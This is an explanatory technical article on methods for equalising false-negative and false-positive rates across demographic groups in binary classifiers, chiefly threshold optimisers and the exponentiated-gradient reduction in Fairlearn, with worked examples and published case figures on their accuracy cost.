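# Equalising error rates across groups in binary classifiers: what threshold optimisers and exponentiated-gradient reductions cost

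## Error rates, groups and the two kinds of correction

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes, positive and negative. Banks use such rules to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals to identify patients who may have a disease, and colleges to predict which students will graduate. These rules often make mistakes at a higher rate for one demographic group than for another. Machine learning researchers have developed methods that equalise error rates across groups. These methods can make a classifier less accurate overall, and much of the debate over them concerns how much accuracy is lost and how much of that loss is avoidable.

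In *Inside the Black Box*, for example, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023) trained several standard models on a nationally representative survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. The models used 27 facts about each student, such as grades, family background and type of school, to predict which students at four-year colleges would hold a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school. One model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It wrongly predicted that 21 per cent of Hispanic graduates would not have a degree by then, compared with 19 per cent of Black graduates, 12 per cent of White graduates and 6 per cent of Asian graduates.

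This was a research model that no college used on applicants, but colleges do use similar predictions in admissions. Whether an error does harm depends on how the prediction is used. A college that admitted students based on this model would turn away capable Hispanic applicants 1.75 times as often as capable White ones. If the college used the predictions to assign tutoring instead, students wrongly predicted to fail would get help they did not need.

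### Scores, cut-offs and the overall error rate

Most classifiers work in two steps. A trained model gives each person a score, often an estimate of the probability that the person's true label is positive. The classifier then makes a positive decision if the score is above a cut-off and a negative one if it is below. Lowering the cut-off identifies more of the people whose true label is positive, but also misclassifies more of those whose true label is negative. Comparing decisions with true labels gives four possible outcomes, which make up the confusion matrix.

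| | Classifier labels positive | Classifier labels negative |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | true positive | false negative |
| Truly negative | false positive | true negative |

The sensitive attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as race, sex or age. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of those members that the classifier labels negative, and the true-positive rate is one minus the FNR. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the group's members with a negative true label that the classifier labels positive.

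These quantities fix the overall error rate. In group g, a share p of the members are truly positive, and the classifier gets a share FNR of those wrong. The other 1 − p are truly negative, and it gets a share FPR of those wrong. Nobody is in both camps, so the group's error rate is the sum of the two parts. Weighting each group by its share w of the whole population gives

overall error rate = Σ over groups g of w_g × [ p_g × FNR_g + (1 − p_g) × FPR_g ]

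The base rate determines how much each kind of mistake counts in this sum, and the weights can be very unequal, as in US lung cancer screening. A committee set the screening rule by hand, but the arithmetic is the same as for a trained model. The US Preventive Services Task Force's 2021 guideline recommends scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years of smoking (packs per day multiplied by years) and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. In *Pack-Year Smoking History*, Potter, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the guideline to 49,703 current and former smokers in a cohort from the southern states, about two thirds of them Black and one third White. It would have missed 42.4 per cent of the Black participants who developed lung cancer and 26.0 per cent of the White ones.

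Only 4.0 per cent of the Black and 5.0 per cent of the White participants developed the disease, and the FPRs were 36.4 and 50.3 per cent. With these figures, the identity gives an error rate of 37 per cent for Black participants, 49 per cent for White participants and 41 per cent overall. The rule missed cancers more often in Black participants, yet their error rate is lower. At a base rate of 4 per cent, one percentage point of FPR adds 24 times as much to the group's error rate as one point of FNR. The overall error rate counts a missed cancer and an unneeded scan equally, though few doctors would consider them equally bad. The same caution applies whenever a researcher measures the downside of fairness in lost accuracy.

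### Why one cut-off misses more people in one group

A single cut-off for everybody can produce a gap in false negative rates between groups, so a gap does not necessarily mean that someone applied a harsher standard to one group.

Suppose a score takes only two values, 0.2 and 0.7, and is calibrated in both groups, so that 20 per cent of the people who score 0.2 and 70 per cent of those who score 0.7 are truly positive, whichever group they belong to. The cut-off is 0.5. In a group of 100 where 60 people score 0.7 and 40 score 0.2, 42 + 8 = 50 people are truly positive, and the classifier misses 8 of them, an FNR of 16 per cent. In another group of 100, 20 people score 0.7 and 80 score 0.2. Here 14 + 16 = 30 people are truly positive, and the classifier misses 16 of them, an FNR of 53 per cent. The FPR is higher in the first group, at 36 per cent compared with 9 per cent in the second. A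 worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has the same two base rates, 50 and 30 per cent, and a finer-grained calibrated score. There too, the group with the higher base rate has the lower FNR and the higher FPR at every cut-off applied to both groups.

The college data broadly follow this pattern. White and Asian students graduated more often, and the model had low FNRs and high FPRs for them. The fit is loose, though, because Hispanic students had both a higher base rate and a slightly higher FNR than Black students.

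Base rates are only part of the matter, as the general formula makes plain. If f_g(r) is the density of a calibrated score r in group g, then at cut-off t

FNR_g(t) = (1 / p_g) × ∫ from 0 to t of r f_g(r) dr

which is the number of true positives scoring below the cut-off over the number of all true positives. The base rate p_g is just the mean of the distribution. Two groups with the same mean can still differ in spread, and then the integral differs too. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, treat this as the normal state of affairs, since one would expect any two groups to differ in both the mean and the variance of their risk. They borrow the economists' term "infra-marginality" for the result. An error rate averages over people far from the cut-off, whereas the question of whether a decision-maker held everyone to one standard concerns the people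 right at it.

Base rates can also differ without a gap in error rates. Suppose a disease is more common in one group but produces the same symptoms in everyone who has it, and a test catches 80 per cent of the sick in either group. The test's FNR is 20 per cent in both, whatever the prevalence. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined a set of causal diagrams linking features, label and group, and found that this is the only simple arrangement among them in which accurate prediction guarantees equal FNRs and FPRs. The guarantee also requires that the model not use group membership. A model that does use it will rate a person with given symptoms as less likely to be ill if that person comes from the group with less illness, which improves the predictions but opens a gap. Pfohl and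 colleagues reasoned about ideal models with unlimited representative data, so a bigger or cleaner training set would not remove gaps of this sort.

In the lung cancer cohort the base rates were close, and the gap in FNRs came from how the score was distributed among patients with cancer. Black patients had a median of 25.3 pack-years at diagnosis and White patients 49.0. Black patients had smoked for nearly as long (43 years against 45) but fewer cigarettes a day (12 against 20). A cut-off at 20 pack-years is therefore close to the middle of the distribution for Black patients but far down the lower tail for White patients. When Potter and colleagues replaced 20 pack-years with 20 years of smoking, the FNRs fell to 14.7 per cent for Black patients and 18.0 per cent for White patients, which nearly closed the gap.

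The FPRs rose to 70.7 and 61.5 per cent, and the overall error rate, calculated from the identity, rose from 41 to about 66 per cent. The new rule measures smoking differently and also makes far more people eligible (71 per cent of the Black and 63 per cent of the White participants, up from 37 and 52 per cent), so the rise in error should not be attributed to parity. A fair test of how parity affects the error rate would hold the number of scans fixed.

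A score can also carry less information about one group. This is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen actual positive scores higher than a randomly chosen actual negative; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit files to mortgage records and found that a widely used American credit score predicted default 7 to 9 per cent less well, by AUC, for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Training a separate model for each group, or giving the disadvantaged group more weight in training, barely helped. About half of the difference came from what was in the files, such as few loans or a short history. A less precise score bunches people around their group's average, and where that average is below the lender's cutoff, good borrowers end up below it too. Where the average is above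 the cutoff, less precision lowers the FNR. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making the score equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in approval rates by roughly half.

A classifier can have unequal error rates across groups even when it ranks the members of each group about equally well. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, argued that requiring equal error rates puts the burden of poor prediction on the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data on the group for which the model predicts poorly. Corbett-Davies and Goel replied with arrest data from Broward County, Florida. Their own model of violent reoffending ranked Black and White defendants about equally well (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75), yet Black defendants had a much higher FPR because their rate of rearrest for violence was 21 per cent, compared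 with 12 per cent for White defendants. When they deliberately blurred the scores of Black defendants, the FPRs became equal only once the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance.

The incentive that Hardt and colleagues describe is real where limited data cause the gap in error rates between groups, as they partly do in credit. If the groups' underlying risks differ, better data may narrow the gap, but only near-perfect prediction is sure to close it.

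### Three goals that go by similar names

Hardt and colleagues defined the two parity conditions that most later work uses. Equal opportunity requires every group to have the same true-positive rate, and therefore the same false-negative rate (FNR), so a plainer name for it is FNR parity. Equalized odds requires equal FNRs and equal false-positive rates (FPRs). Because this is stricter, the best classifier that meets it can be no more accurate than the best one that meets FNR parity alone. A perfect classifier satisfies both conditions.

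A third goal, separate from the other two, is an equal overall error rate in each group. The college model nearly meets it but fails the other two. The first three columns of figures in the table come from Gándara and colleagues, and the last is calculated from those figures using the identity.

| Group | Base rate | FNR | FPR | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% | 24% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 27% |
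| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 25% |

The last column shows that mistakes are about equally common in every group, so an auditor who looked only there would miss that they differ in kind. The predictions are too optimistic about White and Asian students and too pessimistic about Black and Hispanic ones. Equalized odds, in turn, does not guarantee equal overall error rates. If two groups have the same FNR and FPR, their overall error rates still differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (FNR − FPR), which is zero only when the base rates match or FNR equals FPR.

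Sources use the names of these criteria inconsistently. The *Mitigation* page in the documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library, uses "error rate parity" for equal overall error. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) uses "error rate balance" for equal FNRs and FPRs, which is equalized odds. Corbett-Davies and Goel use "equal opportunity" for equal FPRs, because the positive class in their examples is the bad outcome, reoffending or default, and the person wrongly labelled positive is the one with a grievance. It therefore helps to check which outcome each study counts as positive before comparing two studies. What follows is mainly about FNR parity, but it also covers equalized odds because many experiments tested only that stricter condition.

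### Where the two methods fit

Engineers can intervene before, during or after training. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications up to July 2022. Of these, 123 altered the training data, for instance by reweighting examples, 212 changed the training itself, and 56 adjusted a finished model, with some doing more than one. The threshold optimiser, which goes back to Hardt and colleagues, adjusts a finished model by picking a separate cut-off for each group, leaving the model itself unchanged. The exponentiated-gradient reduction (EG), from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), works during training. It refits an ordinary classifier many times, changing the penalties for misclassifying each example. The threshold optimiser needs each person's group when it makes a decision,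 whereas EG needs it only in training. Fairlearn offers both, and its documentation lists FNR parity and equalized odds as goals for either method, but equal overall error for EG alone.

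## How a threshold optimiser closes the gap

A threshold optimiser needs a sample of past cases with known scores, groups and true labels to set each group's cut-off. After that, it needs only each new person's score and group. Hardt and colleagues use the term "derived" predictor for any rule that depends only on these two inputs and, in some cases, a random draw. A bank could therefore correct a model it had bought without retraining it or knowing which features it uses.

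An invented example with two groups of equal size and a calibrated score between 0 and 1 illustrates each step. In group A every score is equally common, so half the members are truly positive. In group B the density of scores falls in a straight line from 2 at a score of 0 to zero at a score of 1, so a third of the members are truly positive. A single cut-off at 0.5 misses 25 per cent of the truly positive members in group A and 50 per cent in group B. The overall error rate is 25 per cent.

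### From ROC curves to cut-offs

The procedure starts with an ROC curve for each group. Each possible cut-off gives the group one FPR and one true-positive rate (TPR), which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a chart. As the cut-off falls from 1 to 0, the point moves from the bottom left corner, where nobody gets a positive label, to the top right, where everybody does. In the example, a cut-off at t gives

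group A: FPR = (1 − t)², TPR = 1 − t²

group B: FPR = (1 − t)³, TPR = 1 − 3t² + 2t³

The optimiser next takes the convex hull of each curve, the smallest shape without dents that contains it. Curves drawn from real data are jagged, and a straight edge of the hull bridges each dent. A classifier can achieve any point on that edge by choosing at random between the cut-offs at its two ends. If it uses each cut-off half the time, its FPR and TPR are halfway between those of the two cut-offs. The hull therefore contains every pair of rates that the group can get from this score.

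For each TPR that both groups could share, the optimiser finds the point at that height on the upper edge of each group's hull, which has the lowest FPR available, and the cut-off that produces it. Using these cut-offs gives the two groups equal FNRs. The optimiser then chooses the shared TPR with the lowest loss, which here is the overall error rate.

| Shared TPR | Cut-off, group A | Cut-off, group B | Overall error rate |
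|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 27.1% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.43 | 26.1% |
| 64.4% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 26.0% |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 26.2% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 26.9% |

The loss always falls to a single minimum and then rises, because on the edge of a hull each further point of TPR adds at least as much FPR as the one before. Hardt and colleagues can therefore use ternary search, which compares the loss at two candidate TPRs, discards the range beyond the worse one, and repeats until the remaining range is very small. In the example, the search would stop at a TPR of 64.4 per cent. Both groups then have an FNR of 35.6 per cent, and the overall error rate is one percentage point higher than before.

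For a calibrated score there is also a formula for the two cut-offs, which makes it easier to see why they move as they do. Giving a positive label to someone with score r is right with probability r and wrong with probability 1 − r, a net gain in accuracy of 2r − 1. It also raises the TPR of that person's group, by an amount proportional to r / π, where π is the share of the whole population that belongs to the group and is truly positive. Suppose the classifier pays a price λ for each unit by which group A's TPR exceeds group B's. A positive label in group A is then worth giving when 2r − 1 − λr / π_A is above zero. In group B the same label narrows the gap, so the price becomes a subsidy. Rearranging gives

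cut-off for A = 1 / (2 − λ / π_A)

cut-off for B = 1 / (2 + λ / π_B)

With λ at zero, both cut-offs are one half. Raising λ moves them apart until the FNRs match, which happens at λ = 0.081 in the example. The cut-off moves further for the group with fewer true positives. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives this formula and a bound on the bias introduced by estimating π from a sample. The bound grows quickly as π shrinks, so the cut-off is least certain for a small group or one with few true positives.

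### When a group needs two cut-offs

The formula gives one fixed cut-off per group. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) states that this requires the score to have a density, meaning that no sizeable block of people shares exactly the same score. The TPR then changes smoothly as the cut-off moves, so each group's cut-off can be set to meet any target exactly.

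Equalized odds is harder because the FPRs must match as well, so both groups have to be at the same point on the chart. Fixed cut-offs can do that only where the ROC curves cross, and the curves may meet only at the corners, where everyone gets the same label. This happens in the example, where group A's curve is above group B's everywhere between them. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved more generally that a classifier without randomness can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on the data, even with unlimited data.

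Hardt and colleagues keep the group with the lower curve on its curve and bring the other group down to the same point, which lies inside that group's hull. The best rates that all groups can share therefore follow whichever curve is lowest, so they are limited by the group for which the score works worst. In the example, the best shared point has an FNR of 36.9 per cent and an FPR of 20.4 per cent. Group B reaches it with a fixed cut-off at 0.41. Group A can reach it by using a fair coin to choose between cut-offs at 0.41 and 0.75.

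Someone in group A with a score of 0.6 falls between the two cut-offs, 0.41 and 0.75, so the coin determines their label. Scores above 0.75 always get a positive label, and scores below 0.41 always get a negative one. About a third of group A is in the middle band, and everyone there has the same chance of a positive label, although people near the top of the band are much more likely to be truly positive than those near the bottom. Someone in group B with a score of 0.6 always gets a positive label. The overall error rate is 27.2 per cent, compared with 26.0 per cent under FNR parity alone.

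In practice FNR parity usually involves some randomness too, because a finite sample has a finite number of scores, so the TPR moves in jumps. In an example in Fairlearn's user guide, a model predicts which diabetes patients will be readmitted to hospital, and the constraint is an equal TPR for women and men. The optimiser uses a cut-off of 0.110 for 63 per cent of women, chosen at random, and 0.096 for the other 37 per cent. A woman who scores 0.10, between the two cut-offs, therefore has a 37 per cent chance of being flagged. A man with the same score has a 0.2 per cent chance, because the men's cut-offs are 0.104, used almost always, and 0.099. The randomness affects only people whose scores fall in the narrow band between their group's two cut-offs.

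Fairlearn applies randomness much more widely for equalized odds. To lower a group's curve when it is too high, the optimiser ignores the score for a random share of the group and gives those people a positive label with a fixed probability. In the same hospital data, with race as the sensitive attribute, it does this to 44.5 per cent of Asian patients, with a fixed probability of 0.511. An Asian patient with the lowest possible score therefore still has a 23 per cent chance of being flagged, and one with the highest possible score has a 22 per cent chance of not being flagged. Both figures are zero for patients recorded as "Other". Mixing two cut-offs, as Hardt and colleagues describe, would not randomise decisions at the very highest and lowest scores, so who is exposed to chance depends partly on the software.

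*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) criticises this randomness as unfair within a group, because chance separates people whom the model cannot distinguish, and as wasteful, because the better-served group loses accuracy while the other group may gain nothing. Tang and Zhang add that people can get around the randomness by reapplying. An applicant who has a 37 per cent chance each time and can apply without limit will eventually be accepted, so the resulting rule is no longer random and generally no longer fair.

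### The optimality guarantee

Hardt and colleagues proved that if a threshold optimiser starts from the Bayes-optimal score R*, no classifier that uses the same information and satisfies the same constraint has a lower expected loss. R* is the true probability that a person is positive, given all the available features and the person's group. With this score, a method that builds fairness into training cannot do better, even though the threshold optimiser leaves the model unchanged. The theorem covers both FNR parity and equalized odds.

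A rule that uses only the score R* and the group can exactly match the accuracy and fairness of any fair classifier that uses all the features. The rule gives each person the label that the classifier would give to someone picked at random from those with the same score and group. People who share a score and a group have the same chance of being truly positive whatever their other features, so this leaves every group's FNR and FPR unchanged.

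The guarantee is only relative to other fair classifiers, so parity can still raise the error rate. If the score in the worked example is Bayes-optimal, no method can reach FNR parity with an error rate below 26.0 per cent, so the one-point rise is due to the parity requirement itself.

No real model produces R*, and a second theorem covers imperfect scores. If R is the score in hand, the fair classifier derived from it satisfies

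expected loss ≤ lowest expected loss under the constraint + 2√2 × d(R, R*)

The expected loss is the average cost of a decision. It has to be bounded, and the proof takes each kind of mistake to cost at most 1, as it does when the loss is the overall error rate. The second term is the loss of the best classifier that meets the constraint, the one derived from R*. The last term contains the conditional Kolmogorov distance, which measures how differently the two scores behave at the same cut-off:

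d(R, R*) = the largest value of | Pr(R > t | group a, label y) − Pr(R* > t | group a, label y) |

Here the maximum is over every cut-off t, both groups and both true labels. Each probability is a TPR for people who are truly positive and an FPR for the rest. The distance is thus the largest difference in any group's TPR or FPR between the ideal score and the real one at the same cut-off. The factor 2√2 is about 2.8, so if no rate differs by more than one percentage point, the imperfect score adds at most about 2.8 points to the error rate.

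That upper bound is loose, because the whole loss from FNR parity in the example is one point. Nobody knows R*, so nobody can calculate the distance for a real model. The distance can also be large without raising the achievable error. Halving every score, for example, changes the rates at any given cut-off but not the ROC curves, which determine the achievable error. The theorem is better read as a reason to train the most accurate score possible and correct it afterwards than as a forecast of the loss. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the joint distribution of scores, groups and labels is known, so their result does not account for sampling error in a small group.

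The guarantee fails if the optimiser starts from yes-or-no labels instead of scores. Each group then has a single point on the chart besides the two corners, and the optimiser can reach other points only by randomising. Suppose the engineer in the example has only the labels from the 0.5 cut-off. The best route to FNR parity is to withdraw a third of group A's positive labels at random, which raises its FNR to group B's 50 per cent without helping anyone in group B. The overall error rate rises by 4.2 points to 29.2 per cent, with 1.0 point coming from parity and 3.2 from discarding the scores. Tang and Zhang proved that a classifier trained under equalized odds is always at least as good as one derived from such labels, and described this result as complementary to the earlier theorem, since a score carries more information than a label.

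### Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer

The difference matters for reading published results because Fairlearn's class for this method, ThresholdOptimizer, for years used a classifier's hard labels by default. Since version 0.10, the default has been to use predicted probabilities where the model supplies them. The release list on piwheels' *fairlearn* page dates that version to December 2023, so earlier experiments that kept the default settings may overstate the performance lost by enforcing parity.

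A user chooses the fairness condition with the `constraints` setting. Both `false_negative_rate_parity` and `true_positive_rate_parity` give FNR parity, and `equalized_odds` gives the stricter condition. The default is `demographic_parity`, which equalises the share of each group that gets a positive label, regardless of true labels. The `objective` setting determines what the optimiser maximises under the constraint. The default is accuracy, and balanced accuracy is available for every constraint. This choice can considerably change the measured loss in performance. The hospital example above uses balanced accuracy, which is partly why its cut-offs are so low. Under the single-rate constraints, a user can also maximise the selection rate, the TPR or the true-negative rate.

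Fairlearn tries a grid of 1,000 values for the shared rate instead of using ternary search. By default, it trains the model and sets the cut-offs on the same data. If the model has partly memorised that data, its scores will separate the classes better there than for new people, and the gap may reopen in use. To avoid this, the user can supply an already trained model with the `prefit` setting and set the cut-offs on fresh data.

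Fairlearn's threshold optimiser requires each person's sensitive attribute at prediction time, passed separately from their features, even if the underlying model doesn't use it. The rule is usually random for some people, so two calls with the same data can give different labels. Users who want reproducible output have to pass a whole number as the optional `random_state` argument.

### Allowing some slack

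Exact parity can reduce accuracy considerably, because closing the last part of the gap adds the most error. In the worked example, allowing the two FNRs to differ by five percentage points moves the cut-offs to 0.57 and 0.42 and lowers the error rate from 26.0 to 25.6 per cent, recovering about a third of the lost accuracy.

Finding the best cut-offs for a given slack is more complicated than finding them for exact parity, because the groups' rates can differ and searching over a single shared rate is no longer enough. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, solved this with a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Its unknowns are one point (FPR_g, TPR_g) for each group g.

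1. Compute each group's ROC curve and its convex hull. With finite data the hull is a polygon, so requiring a group's point to stay inside it takes one linear inequality per side.
2. For every pair of groups, require the rates to differ by no more than the slack r. Equalized odds needs this for both the FPR and the TPR.
3. Average the group FPRs, weighting each by the group's share of all true negatives, and average the TPRs by share of all true positives. This gives one overall FPR and one overall TPR.
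4. Minimise c₀ × p₀ × FPR + c₁ × p₁ × (1 − TPR), where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the population that are truly negative and truly positive, and c₀ and c₁ are the costs of a false positive and a false negative.
5. For each group, build the cut-off or random mix of cut-offs that produces the chosen point.

Setting r to zero gives exact parity, and setting it to one removes the constraint and gives the most accurate cut-offs. When both costs are 1, the quantity in the fourth step is the overall error rate. A hospital that regards a missed cancer as twenty times as bad as an unneeded scan can set the cost of a false negative to twenty times that of a false positive.

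Slack can also reduce the need for randomisation. In Cruz and Hardt's illustration of equalized odds, exact parity requires some groups' points to lie inside their hulls, which only random decisions can achieve. With a slack of 0.05, every group's point lies on the edge of its hull and the best solution needs no randomisation.

Cruz and Hardt released their method as a Python package, error_parity, and used it in a large comparison of fairness methods. The package applies the slack to FNR parity alone or to equalized odds. Fairlearn added a slack setting, `tol`, in version 0.13.0 (October 2025), but it does not work with equalized odds. Neither package's slack setting handles several fairness conditions at once. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extended the approach to combinations such as equalized odds with predictive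 parity, which requires a positive prediction to be equally likely to be correct in every group. They too choose target rates within each group's hull and then adjust the classifier to meet them.

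## How the exponentiated-gradient reduction closes the gap

The exponentiated-gradient reduction (EG) retrains the model, whereas a threshold optimiser corrects it after training. It is called a reduction because it turns the hard problem of training a classifier under a fairness constraint into a series of easier ones. Each of these is ordinary training with a weight on every example, so any learning algorithm that accepts weights can be used, such as one that fits a logistic regression or boosted decision trees. That algorithm needs no information about the groups or the constraint.

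### The constraint as a pair of inequalities

Agarwal and colleagues look for the lowest overall error rate among classifiers that satisfy a list of linear constraints. Each constraint compares averages of the classifier's decisions over different sets of people. For FNR parity, these sets are the true positives in each group and the true positives in all groups together. If TPR_g is the rate in group g and TPR is the rate among all true positives, the constraints for every group g are

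TPR_g − TPR ≤ c

TPR − TPR_g ≤ c

where c is the slack. Two groups therefore give four inequalities, and setting c to zero demands exact parity.

The slack limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice the slack. In an example from Fairlearn's user guide, the classifier finds three of the four positives in one group and one of the three in the other. The groups' TPRs are 75 and 33 per cent, and the overall TPR is 57 per cent. The groups are 18 and 24 points from the overall TPR, but 42 points from each other. Cruz and Hardt's linear programme limits the gap between each pair of groups directly, so a slack of 0.05 is stricter there than in EG.

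The reduction requires that the sets of people whose rates it compares do not depend on the classifier's decisions. Equalized odds, equal selection rates and equal overall error all meet this condition. Predictive parity does not, because it concerns the people the classifier labels positive, and retraining changes who they are.

### A price on each violation

Ordinary training software minimises error and has no place for constraints. Agarwal and colleagues therefore move the constraints into the quantity to be minimised, giving each one a multiplier λ_k, which is never negative and works as a price:

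L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ over constraints k of λ_k × (violation_k(Q) − c)

Here Q is a classifier or a random mixture of classifiers, and violation_k(Q) is the left-hand side of inequality k. The function L is called the Lagrangian. Breaking a constraint raises L in proportion to the excess, and satisfying one with room to spare lowers it.

The right multipliers aren't known in advance, so the algorithm finds them by treating L as the payoff in a two-player game. The players are two steps of the algorithm: one chooses Q to minimise L, and the other chooses the multipliers to maximise it, subject to a limit M on their sum. When Q violates a constraint, increasing that constraint's multiplier raises L. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice. Q then has an error no higher than that of any mixture that satisfies the constraints, and it can violate them only by a small amount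 that depends on M.

### One round, step by step

The two groups of 100 people from the earlier example, whose calibrated scores were either 0.2 or 0.7, can illustrate a round. Group A has 50 actual positives and group B has 30. An ordinary classifier labels everyone with a score of 0.7 positive, which gives a TPR of 84 per cent in A, 47 per cent in B and 70 per cent on average. Suppose that the model sees each person's group as well as the score, and that the only nonzero multiplier is 0.1, on the constraint that B's TPR must not be below the average.

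1. **Set the cost of each label.** A wrong label costs 1, as in ordinary training. A correct negative label costs nothing. FNR parity changes only the cost of giving a true positive a positive label, which becomes

   λ_g / p_g − (Σ over all groups h of λ_h) / p

   where p_g is the share of the training data that belongs to group g and is truly positive, and p is the share that is truly positive in any group. λ_g is the multiplier for being above the average minus the multiplier for being below it. Here λ_A is 0, λ_B is −0.1, p_A is 0.25, p_B is 0.15 and p is 0.40. The cost is 0.1 / 0.40 = +0.25 in A and −0.1 / 0.15 + 0.25 = −0.417 in B. A correct positive label in A now costs a quarter as much as a mistake, because it raises the average that B has to reach.

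2. **Turn the costs into weights.** An example's weight is the difference between the costs of its two possible labels.

   | Training example | Cost of a negative label | Cost of a positive label | Weight |
   |---|---|---|---|
   | True positive in A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
   | True positive in B | 1 | −0.417 | 1.417 |
   | True negative in either group | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the multiplier were above 0.4, a positive label would have a higher loss than a negative one for A's true positives, so the algorithm would switch their labels to negative in the training data.

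3. **Refit the model on the weighted data.** If true positives have weight W and true negatives have weight 1, a positive label is the cheaper choice for scores above 1 / (1 + W). The cut-offs are therefore 0.571 in A and 0.414 in B. The threshold optimiser's formula gives the same two cut-offs when its price on the gap between the groups is 0.0625. In this population nobody scores between 0.2 and 0.7, so the refit leaves every label as it was.

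4. **Update the prices.** B is still 23 points below the average and A is 14 points above it. For each constraint, the algorithm keeps a running total θ_k. It adds η × (violation_k − c) to the total, where η is a learning rate, and sets the next price to

   λ_k = M × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ over all constraints j of exp(θ_j))

The exponential update that gives the method its name raises the penalty weight on a violated constraint by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. It lowers the weight on a constraint met with room to spare in the same way.

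5. **Check whether to stop.** The algorithm averages the classifiers from all the rounds so far, which gives a random mixture, and averages the prices too. It then calculates how much each player could gain by abandoning its average. For the learner this takes one more refit, at the average prices. The price-setter's best alternative is to put the whole of M on the most violated constraint, or to charge nothing if the mixture satisfies them all. The algorithm stops when neither gain exceeds a chosen tolerance, ν.

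In the first round all the totals are zero, so the penalties for being above and below the average are equal and cancel out. The first refit therefore produces the ordinary, unconstrained classifier.

### Why the result is a random mixture

In the example, the Lagrange multiplier rises until it reaches 0.229, when group A's cut-off passes 0.7. The next refit labels nobody in group A positive, so A's TPR falls to zero while B's stays at 47 per cent, which violates the constraints in the opposite direction. The multiplier then falls, and a later refit restores the original classifier. The refits can keep alternating between these two classifiers without either reaching parity.

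A mixture that uses the original classifier five ninths of the time and the one that rejects all of group A four ninths of the time has a TPR of 47 per cent in both groups. Its overall error rate is 29.3 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the original classifier and 36 per cent for the other. With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.229 and no slack, L is also 29.3 per cent for each of the two classifiers, so they are equally good by the learner's criterion.

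Mixing also guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, because the error rate and TPRs of a mixture are weighted averages of those of its members and are therefore linear in the weights. An equilibrium may not exist if only single classifiers are allowed.

Fairlearn's implementation predicts by picking one classifier at random for each person, using the mixture's weights as probabilities. Chance affects only people about whom the classifiers disagree. In the example, these are the 60 people in group A who score 0.7, and each has a 56 per cent chance of a positive label. A threshold optimiser using the same score would treat them the same way. But with a real model, the classifiers in EG's mixture can differ in how they use every feature, so the people affected by chance may not all fall within a narrow band of a single score.

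### Slack, the price limit and the number of rounds

Agarwal and colleagues proved two bounds for the training data. The mixture's error is at most 2ν above the lowest error of any mixture whose violations stay within the slack. Each of its violations exceeds its slack by at most (1 + 2ν) / M. When M is 100 and ν is small, this excess is at most about one percentage point.

Raising M, the limit on the Lagrange multipliers, enforces the constraint more tightly, but the worst-case number of rounds grows with M². For FNR parity between two groups, Agarwal and colleagues' theorem gives a maximum of 16 × M² × ln 5 / ν² rounds, or about 2.6 billion when M is 100 and ν is 0.01.

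Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default. It can stop this early because, after the first round, it also solves a linear programme for the best mixture of the classifiers found so far, and keeps the result if it is closer to equilibrium than the running average. In the example, the linear programme would find the weights of five ninths and four ninths as soon as both classifiers existed. If 50 rounds are not enough, Fairlearn returns the best mixture it has found and records the remaining distance from equilibrium as `best_gap_` (*exponentiated_gradient.py*). When a paper omits this number, readers cannot tell whether a high error rate came from the constraint or from an unfinished search.

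Fairlearn's `eps` setting can also mislead users. It defaults to 0.01 and sets M to 1 / `eps`. Before version 0.5.0 it also set the slack, which users now set separately with `difference_bound` in the constraint, but the documentation still describes `eps` as the allowed violation. A user who raises `eps` to 0.1 to allow a wider gap leaves the slack unchanged and lowers M to 10, so the classifier may exceed the slack by about ten percentage points.

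### Small groups and flexible models

The guarantees are weaker for people outside the training data, especially those in small groups. For most common families of models, Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 / √n, where n is the number of training examples. For FNR parity, the bound on a group's distance from the average TPR shrinks in proportion to 1 / √n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in that group whose true label is positive.

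Suppose a training set has 10,000 people, and 5 per cent of them belong to a group with a base rate of 10 per cent. That group has only 50 positive examples. Since 1 / √n is 0.01 for the whole set and 0.14 for those 50 examples, the guarantee on the group's TPR is, apart from constants, about 14 times looser than the guarantee on overall error. The proof's bound on the difference between a group's observed and true TPR includes the term 2 / √n_g, where n_g is the group's number of positive examples. Here that term is 28 percentage points.

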